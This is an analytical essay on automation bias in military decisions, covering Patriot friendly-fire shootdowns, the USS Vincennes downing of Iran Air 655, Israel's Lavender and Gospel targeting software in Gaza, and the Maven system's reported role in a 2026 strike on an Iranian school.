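The rival explanation is that the crews trusted Patriot because they had little other information. Two of the three shortfalls that the Defense Science Board identified support this. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft were also inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortfall, that Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, supports Hawley's explanation.

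(The Board's published summary describes "a complex chain of events and failures". Kahn and colleagues credit it with a "Swiss cheese" model and with the words "some human and some machine", neither of which appears there.)

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meet two of the three conditions for automation bias. Patriot's label was wrong and they followed it, which is a commission error. The case for the third condition, usable contrary evidence, is weak. The IFF query seemed to confirm the label, and the information that would have contradicted it, such as the flight plans of returning aircraft, could reach them only over a poor radio link. Someone who knew how broad Patriot's criteria were might have doubted the label anyway, but the Army had not taught crews to look for false alarms. So it is hard to say that they trusted the machine more than the available evidence warranted.

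In the F/A-18's case, the order to ready the launchers was mainly a mistake about the system's mode. If the tactical director believed the false track, that was reasonable unless the information he had contradicted it. The failure to abort the missile is more likely to have been automation bias. If the Army board was right that he had enough evidence to stop it, he may well have trusted Patriot too much in those last seconds. But he may also have been too slow to realise that a missile he had not meant to fire was on its way.

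The crews in both incidents noticed the track and responded to it, so neither case looks much like a lapse of attention. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, wanted to know how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But without more information, greater vigilance might only have made these crews respond sooner.

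The engagement record also helps to explain why crews would believe the label. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft. A crew that fired whenever Patriot reported a missile would therefore have been right about 82% of the time, and ignoring a true report could have let through a missile that the coalition feared might carry chemicals. (The count leaves out any reports on which crews did not fire.)

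The average combines two labels that differed in accuracy. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only supposed anti-radiation missile engaged was the Tornado. No crew could have known these figures in the first days of the war, but before it started the Army could have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and tightened the criteria.

Automation bias therefore describes the Army better than the two soldiers in the van. The Army had the test results, the close calls from 1991 and the exercises in which IFF had failed, and it still chose a way of operating that depended on Patriot's labels being right. Kahn and colleagues are right to treat this as an organisational failure. Their account is less convincing where it suggests that the operators' own bias explains the deaths, because even a more sceptical crew would have needed other information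 to check the labels against.

### What the Army changed

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

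The Army then accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. It increased oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught soldiers how to query the system about a label. It also tried out new software and a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

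The Defense Science Board had recommended more oversight, a fix for Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Oversight alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew already controlled the decision to fire. The British changes were aimed more directly at the missing evidence. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

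Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of the new software and command post, simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to it, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. By then the Army no longer insisted that Patriot was always right, so the test is some evidence that poor information produces such errors even without an official policy of trust. But training for the test had also gone badly, so the results cannot show how much poor information and poor training each contributed.

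In 2017, Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened its training, and soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. He had come to doubt that any amount of training would be enough, and wrote that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

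## The USS Vincennes and the Aegis system

The US Navy's counterpart to Patriot is Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that protects warships from air attack. On 3 July 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. They thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's computers recorded it climbing.

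The CSET report uses the case to show that people can also fail by trusting a machine too little. The official investigation only partly supports this. The crew failed to use accurate data, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and there is little sign that anyone aboard distrusted the system.

### How the Navy staffs and trains for Aegis

Kahn and colleagues find "a bias towards the human" in the Navy's staffing, doctrine and training for Aegis. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to direct as many air units as possible to a contact that did not reply.

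The manual is weak evidence about the Vincennes because the Navy issued it three years after the shootdown. It also told sailors who were short of time to assume that a contact without the correct IFF reply was an enemy, so a sailor could distrust the equipment as instructed and still shoot down an airliner.

Having several people judge a track helps most if they judge it separately, which the crew of the Vincennes mostly didn't do. Captain Will Rogers had rearranged his team for the Persian Gulf so that his best air-defence officer sat beside him as an adviser. A less experienced officer, who had not completed his qualification, took over coordinating the ship's own air defence. The adviser also had to handle radio reports on the air and surface fighting. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later wrote that the change had in effect removed a double check on the information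 reaching the captain.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship. The tapes recorded each track's position and IFF replies second by second. They also recorded what most operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and his two senior officers did at theirs.

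The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. At about 06:15 UTC, a helicopter crew from the Vincennes reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on them. The Vincennes and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on the boats at 06:43 and kept fighting them throughout the airliner's flight.

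Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. It flew within its assigned 20-nautical-mile-wide airway, about three miles from the centre line. Its transponder replied to queries with the code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that civil aircraft use.

The ranges (in nautical miles) and altitudes below come from the ship's data and its radio warnings.

| Time (UTC) | Range | Altitude | What the crew did |
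|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labelled the track "Unknown-Assumed Enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor had checked the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The ship sent its first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; headquarters agreed but told it to warn the aircraft first |
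| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Just before the end of this minute, an operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship launched two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. According to Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, the pilots had sent a routine radio message eleven seconds before the launch.

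Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the command centre. At about 06:51 an officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

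US ships sent nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. The crew treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostile intent, but it was weak evidence, because an airline pilot who had not heard the warnings or did not realise they were for him would also have kept silent. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the international frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

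The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) held its own inquiry and found that only one request for identification was specific to the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was presumably the last warning on the international frequency, in which the frigate USS Sides gave the code 6760. ICAO also found that the Vincennes could not listen to the airliner's conversations with air traffic controllers.

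The ICAO Council attributed the loss to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft" in a resolution reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). This support for Fogarty's findings is not fully independent. Iran complained that ICAO had taken much of its account from the US report without being able to corroborate it, and ICAO could hardly have reconstructed events inside the ship without American evidence. The airliner's climb and its code are better supported because sailors on the Sides observed both.

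### Where the F-14 came from

The report of an F-14 started with a real IFF reply. At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had answered in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with code 1100. US intelligence associated this code with Iranian F-14s. But the airliner had no Mode II equipment, and the ship's tapes show that the plane replied only in Mode III.

The US Department of Defense report traces the mistake to a separate instrument, the Remote Control Indicator, which displayed IFF replies from one selected area. Selecting a track set this area to the aircraft's position at that moment, but the area did not then follow the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without adjusting the area. The instrument could therefore have picked up replies from a military aircraft parked at the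 airfield, especially as atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. This explanation is likely but unproven, because nobody has identified the military aircraft.

Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the track again after the report and received only a Mode III reply. That reply should have raised doubts, but at about the same time a colleague tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen.

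Judged by the four questions, this part of the case is closer to automation bias than to its opposite. The crew accepted a misleading instrument reading and kept to it after a second query failed to confirm it. It isn't a clean example, because the supervisor, not the equipment, had connected the code with the airliner. A Mode III reply also could not rule out a fighter, since military aircraft can use that mode too.

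The airline timetable was further evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14. Flight 655 was the first airliner due out of Bandar Abbas that day, and the next was not due until 12:40 local time, more than two hours later. Iran argues that the crew should therefore have expected Flight 655 at any moment. The argument is strong, though ICAO found that the flight normally left close to schedule, so someone who saw that it was past the departure time had some reason to rule it out.

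### What Aegis measured and what the crew concluded

Kahn and colleagues write in the CSET report that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. *What is Human in Judgment*, also by Kahn and colleagues, uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

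The investigation contradicts them on the identification. Aegis recorded the airliner's movements and its IFF code correctly, but neither of these is an identity.

| | Ship's recorded data | What the crew reported or entered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |
| Altitude | Rising throughout | Falling shortly before launch |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
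| Identity | No aircraft type measured | "Unknown-Assumed Enemy", then F-14 |

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not even judge the size of a contact. Aegis can label tracks automatically, but the crew had assigned the identity stored for this one, and it was wrong.

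Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, so the crew could have inferred that it was probably an airliner. Two sailors on the Sides saw a code in the 6700s and took the aircraft for a "Haj flight", as ships' crews often called this service. They recalled reporting it to their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

The correction weakens the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so the crew had none to reject. They did have correct measurements, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on these alone.

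### Distrust, expectation or the display?

The ship's warnings suggest that the crew did not disbelieve the correct altitude shown by Aegis. The sailors who broadcast them gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, in agreement with the system's data, so they were evidently willing to use its figures. Anyone who had compared one warning with the next would have noticed that the aircraft was climbing.

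The best evidence for distrust is the testimony of the air-defence adviser who passed the reports of a descent to Rogers. The adviser said that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. But according to Crist, he never checked the altitude on the console directly in front of him, so he relied on their reports without comparing them with the data. Rogers did not usually consult his own readout either, because his operators had more training in reading one.

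The crew relied too heavily on their colleagues, which works much like automation bias except that the trusted source is a person. The operators had usually been right, and nobody checked them, although the crew had the means to. More human judgment gave no protection here because the people involved were relying on one another.

The second explanation is that the crew saw what they expected to see. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical staff examined the case after the formal hearings and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the facts to fit it. The tactical information coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking. He worried that his superiors were forgetting it because of the gunboats, so he gave updates on it at every opportunity, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His readout would have shown the altitude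 rising as he reported that it was falling.

Calling this scenario fulfilment risks the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel criticise, since the main evidence that the coordinator distorted the data is that he got it wrong. Fogarty also raises a simpler possibility, that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. The range really was falling, from 15 miles to ten. The coordinator later remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet and ten miles at launch. It was actually at almost 13,000 feet, so his memory would fit such a mix-up.

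A mix-up could have started the error, and the crew's expectations help explain why nobody questioned it. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, though they may only have been repeating what they had heard.

Their memories are little help in deciding between the two accounts. Several sailors recalled an altitude of around 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch, and the ship's report later that day included this figure. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading from 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. The mistake also reached Washington, where Crowe at first announced that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

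The Sides is a rough comparison. Its captain had also heard the aircraft called an F-14, but he judged it no threat, partly because of its course and because it was emitting no radar signals. He was not in a gunfight, which supports the idea that stress mattered. But the aircraft was also not flying towards his ship, so he had less reason to be alarmed.

The third explanation concerns the display. Four large screens in the command centre showed each track's position, course and speed, but they could not show its altitude in real time. An operator had to select the track and read its altitude as a number on a small console display, and he had to remember the previous number to tell whether the track was rising. Rogers had his large screen set to the gunboats. Fogarty and Crowe both praised Aegis for working as designed, but Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens,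 and Crowe suggested marking a track as "ascending" or "descending".

A better display would probably have helped Rogers and his adviser, who had little attention to spare. The display explains the coordinator's error less well, because he had the altitude in front of him. Even a single glance at the altitude should have made the adviser suspicious, because he was hearing that the aircraft had started to descend from about 11,000 feet, and his console would have shown it at more than 12,000.

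Expectation, perhaps combined with confusion between range and altitude, seems to explain the false report best. The display and the way the team was organized help explain why nobody corrected it in the 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Distrust of Aegis explains less than any of these factors.

### Did the altitude matter?

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent caused the shootdown. Crist thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered the warnings.

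The sequence of events gives each of them some support. Before anyone told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, the ship had announced that it intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, so he already believed he was facing an F-14. But he waited when it reached that distance, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He fired only after he heard about the descent. By then the aircraft was also ten miles closer, so we can't separate the effect of the report from that of the shrinking distance.

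Crist and Crowe also disagreed about the adviser. Crist issued him a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter at Crowe's suggestion. Crowe was right about data in general, but this one report could change the captain's decision, and checking it required looking at one number. Crowe himself recommended that in future an air-defence officer should confirm such reports when the captain is close to firing.

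Fogarty also recommended making the IFF instrument follow the selected track automatically. He proposed that some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners, with the right codes, close to simulated enemies. This would give crews useful practice in telling the two apart under pressure, which they rarely had to do. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners.

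The Navy's reliance on human judgment has not ended mistaken shootdowns. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18. The loss alone does not establish whether trust in automation was to blame. A crew may fire on a friendly aircraft because they believe a wrong label, because they overrule a correct one, or because their equipment or training leaves them unable to tell whether the label is correct.

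## Lavender and Gospel: Israel's AI targeting tools in Gaza

Patriot and Aegis crews had a few minutes at most to judge a single aircraft. In the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel Defense Forces (IDF) officers worked through long lists of people and buildings that software had helped to compile. Some later told journalists that they had spent about 20 seconds approving each name. They also said their orders did not require further checks, so the quick approvals may reflect those orders as well as automation bias. The IDF disputes much of their account.

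### What the tools do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites to attack. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes it as machine-learning software that combines hundreds of predictive algorithms. Gospel searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and gives soldiers the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket.

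The main attraction was speed. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, as saying that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it gives high scores to people who resemble them, for instance because they share a WhatsApp group with a militant or often change phones. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a potential target. A person has to choose that threshold, and lowering it increases the number of potential targets.

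A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software would also give high scores to civilians whose phone use resembled theirs. An officer who checked such a score against the same phone records might well find that the records supported it.

### From the data to the commander

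Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. With Gospel, an analyst vets the recommendation and a senior officer adds it to a "target bank". Sources told the Washington Post that vetting a recommendation from either tool took between three minutes and five hours.

They also said the checks on Lavender weakened. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the IDF reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male.

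An analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who approved a recommended target may have been badly informed, but he can hardly have shown automation bias, since he did not know he was relying on a machine.

Once officers had approved a name, they needed a place to strike. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when the person entered his family's home. They also needed an estimate of how many civilians the strike might kill. A soldier told the Post that for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit's software divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared and the case could go to a commander.

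The soldier was stunned by how crude this was, because children often have no phone and adults switch theirs off or run out of power. If half the people still in the district had no working phone, a reading of 25% would mean half the residents were still there. A commander who knew this and trusted the green light anyway would be showing automation bias, but the soldier did not say what the commanders knew.

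### The reporting and the denials

The account of the 20-second reviews comes from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous, and obtained documents. The anonymity is unsurprising, because describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel. But because of it, readers can't tell whether some of the officers may have also spoken to the Post, so the agreement between the two investigations is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

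Human Rights Watch (2024) drew partly on the same kind of press reports but also examined data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. Its news release *Gaza* says the military had not answered detailed questions that Human Rights Watch sent in May 2024. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

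The IDF responded to the Lavender story on its website on 3 April 2024, the day the story appeared (The Washington Times, 2024). In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The table compares the IDF's position with what the sources told +972 and the Post.

| Question | Sources who spoke to reporters | IDF |
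|---|---|---|
| Does Gospel help to produce targets? | Yes, including private homes | Yes |
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Who checks a name? | An analyst with less and less other evidence; at times, someone who confirmed only that the target was male | An analyst, who must examine each target independently |
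| How many civilians could a strike kill? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, early in the war | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| How often was a name wrong? | About 10% of the time | No figure |

The two accounts of the checks could both be accurate, because the IDF describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. The IDF's denial that it uses AI to make predictions about people is harder to accept. In footage obtained by +972 of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The lecture is good evidence that the IDF had such a tool, but it doesn't show how officers used it after October 2023.

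Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023, the IDF's spokesperson publicised Gospel as a tool for doing so.

The officers' accounts partly conflict. Several said the IDF gave blanket approval for using Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. If he is right, much of that bombing came before the blanket approval, and Lavender's effect was probably smaller than the +972 investigation suggests. It is also unknown how many people on the list the IDF attacked, how many names analysts rejected, and what score was enough to make someone a target.

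### What a 10% error rate would mean

Sources told +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. They also said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90% of them correct. If both figures are accurate, and the rate in the sample held for the whole list, then

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

people were on the list by mistake. This is not an estimate of how many people the IDF killed by mistake, since it did not attack everyone on the list.

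The 10% must be a share of the people Lavender marked, not of everyone it scored. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so wrongly marking 10% of its civilians would have put more than 200,000 people on the list.

The size of the sample adds some uncertainty. If the staff checked 400 names, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 mistakes.

The staff's definition of a correct name could matter more. On these figures, 33,300 names were correct, but according to +972, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. The two numbers don't strictly conflict, because the list also covered Islamic Jihad and the estimate was approximate. But one officer said that the IDF at times defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the list included police and civil defence workers. If the staff counted them as correct when checking the sample,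 more than 10% of the people on the list were not fighters.

The same officer said that they also "attacked at a lower threshold" on days when they ran out of targets, because superiors kept shouting at them to bring more. The names that a lower threshold adds are usually more doubtful than the rest. If a strict threshold gave 20,000 names, of which 5% were wrong, and a looser one gave 37,000, of which 10% were wrong, the looser list would have 2,700 more mistakes. All of them would be among the 17,000 added names, so almost 16% of those names would be wrong. An officer who relied on the 10% average while working through the added names would underestimate how many were wrong.

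The reported check could not have caught most of these mistakes. Officers spent their 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. This would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. The officer who described the check said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval.

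### Bias built into the process

International law requires armed forces to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not a civilian. This is one of the duties known as precautions in attack. Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out this duty, but most international lawyers regard the duty as binding on all states. The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality.

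Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that decision-support systems need little regulation because a human still decides. They argue that the speed and scale of targeting, the systems' errors and the users' cognitive biases can together lead armed forces to breach their duty to take precautions. On this view, the targeting process itself produces automation bias by giving people more recommendations than they can examine.

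Some of the testimony fits this well. The officer who described the voice check said he and his colleagues had at first looked for the software's mistakes, but checked less after finding that it was usually right. People in experiments also tend to check less when an aid is consistently accurate. The officer also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

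The number of names alone did not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked at the centre that produced targets. If all of them had spent eight hours a day on nothing but Lavender's list, they could have given each of the 37,000 names an hour and finished in just over 15 days, or given each five hours and finished in 77. At 20 seconds per name, they could have finished in under an hour. The soldiers had other work too, including vetting Gospel's targets, but the time available for each name still depended on how quickly the IDF wanted to strike.

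That matters legally because an army can more easily claim that further checks were not feasible when a missile is approaching than when it has set the pace itself. Supporters of the technology reply that delay also leads to deaths. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. But this assumes that most of the targets are real and that destroying them shortens the war, and the software's speed doesn't prove either.

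### A threshold set by command

The alternative reading is that commanders knew the software made mistakes and decided to accept them. In a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, experts in law and AI warfare attributed the destruction to deliberate human decisions. The technology journalist Brian Merchant said that "the problem is what the AI lets militaries do."

The officers' words support this reading more strongly. One explained that even without knowing whether the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". Another thought that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that the IDF was willing to accept the margin of error. Both men had an error rate for the software and believed that their superiors had accepted it, so neither was overestimating the software.

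Policy also determined how many civilians a strike could kill. In the US campaign against Islamic State, the American general Peter Gersten said, an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

This policy could cause far more deaths than the software's mistakes. Suppose the IDF bombs 100 homes, 10 of the targeted men are civilians, and each strike also kills 10 other civilians. (One officer gave the example of a house with one operative and 10 civilians.) The strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. With perfect identification, the IDF would bomb only the 90 real militants' homes and kill 900 civilians, a reduction of about 11%. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would rule out all 100 strikes, even if the software's mistakes went uncorrected.

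A fixed limit also raises a legal problem. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that relying on numerical models can displace the judgment about context that proportionality requires. Proportionality depends on the military advantage of each strike, so it is hard to see how one number could be right for every junior militant. This objection would apply equally to a target list compiled by hand.

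Automation bias is therefore the weaker explanation for why the officers approved the names. It applies only when people have contrary evidence they could reasonably use, but these officers had seconds per name and no instruction to open the underlying files. An officer who had more time and skipped the files because they trusted Lavender would be a better example.

Whether the commanders showed automation bias is harder to judge, because it depends on what they believed. If they assumed that the 90% result still held after the threshold had fallen, they relied on the software more than their evidence warranted, which is automation bias at the level of the organisation. If they expected more mistakes and went ahead, accepting those mistakes was a policy. They had some warning, since former officials told the Post that an earlier audit had found a language-processing tool less accurate than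 a human officer. The intelligence unit had also cut its Arabic specialists, who might have noticed such errors.

Both readings depend on the reports being broadly right. According to an article in the journal *JUSTICE*, the IDF uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and later stages include corroboration and a review by legal advisers. If officers always followed that procedure, neither reading applies.

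### Records that would settle it

The evidence that could decide between bias and policy is in the IDF's own files.

| Record | Sign of operators' bias | Sign of command policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders | Required a full check and allowed time for it | Waived the check, or demanded too many targets for it |
| Review logs | Analysts approved names after opening files that contradicted them, or had time to open the files and did not | Analysts had no time to open the files |
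| Dates | Checking declined while the orders stayed the same | Checking declined when the orders changed |
| Audits by score | Analysts believed the software was more accurate than the audits showed | Commanders lowered the threshold knowing that mistakes would increase |

The number of names that analysts rejected would also be useful, but only together with a later check of whether the analysts were right. A low rejection rate could mean that they deferred to a bad list or that the list was good. Any armed force with similar software, including the United States with its Maven system, could keep such records. It could also add names already known to be wrong and count how many its analysts reject. An experiment with Israeli personnel can show how people respond to such advice, but not which orders these officers had.

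Court proceedings might make some of the files public. According to the Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb. The court can ask a state for documents but cannot force it to hand them over.

In early 2025, the Washington Post reported that Google had been "directly assisting" the IDF and Israel's defence ministry, according to Common Dreams. One Google employee warned in a document that the military would turn to Amazon if Google did not quickly provide more access. This is evidence of how much the IDF wanted the technology, but not of how carefully officers checked the results.

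## Maven and AI-assisted intelligence in the 2026 Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that recommends targets. That day US missiles destroyed a primary school, which Maven had reportedly recommended as a military site. Later in the spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report based on a chatbot's mistake. People may have relied too much on AI in both cases. But commanders reportedly approved Iranian targets despite warnings that the data were old, which looks more like haste than too much trust in AI. The Pentagon has not published the evidence that could show whether overreliance on AI was to blame.

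### What Maven does

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications in one interface. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Palantir Technologies, a data-analytics company, built it under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven has more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

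Maven also contains Claude, a language model (software trained on text to produce text) made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, also writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in Iran. Neither account establishes which part of the software ranked a particular site. The drafted justifications could encourage automation bias, because a lawyer who starts from a finished argument for a strike has to work out the case against it without help.

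Maven recommends targets but does not launch weapons. A target passes through a series of steps that the military calls the "kill chain", which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is now in the middle of this chain. People supply the intelligence it uses, and people review and approve its recommendations.

A 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do with about 20 people the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists before the attack on Iran from hours to several minutes. Neither figure measures accuracy or the time anyone spent checking that the database's description of a target was still correct. A staff of 20 also has fewer people who might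 notice that something is wrong.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. (The number 168 appears in some accounts as the children alone and in others as a minimum for all the dead, which may explain much of the difference.)

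The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the base to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls, and the school had its own website. Satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting.

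The US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. One American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

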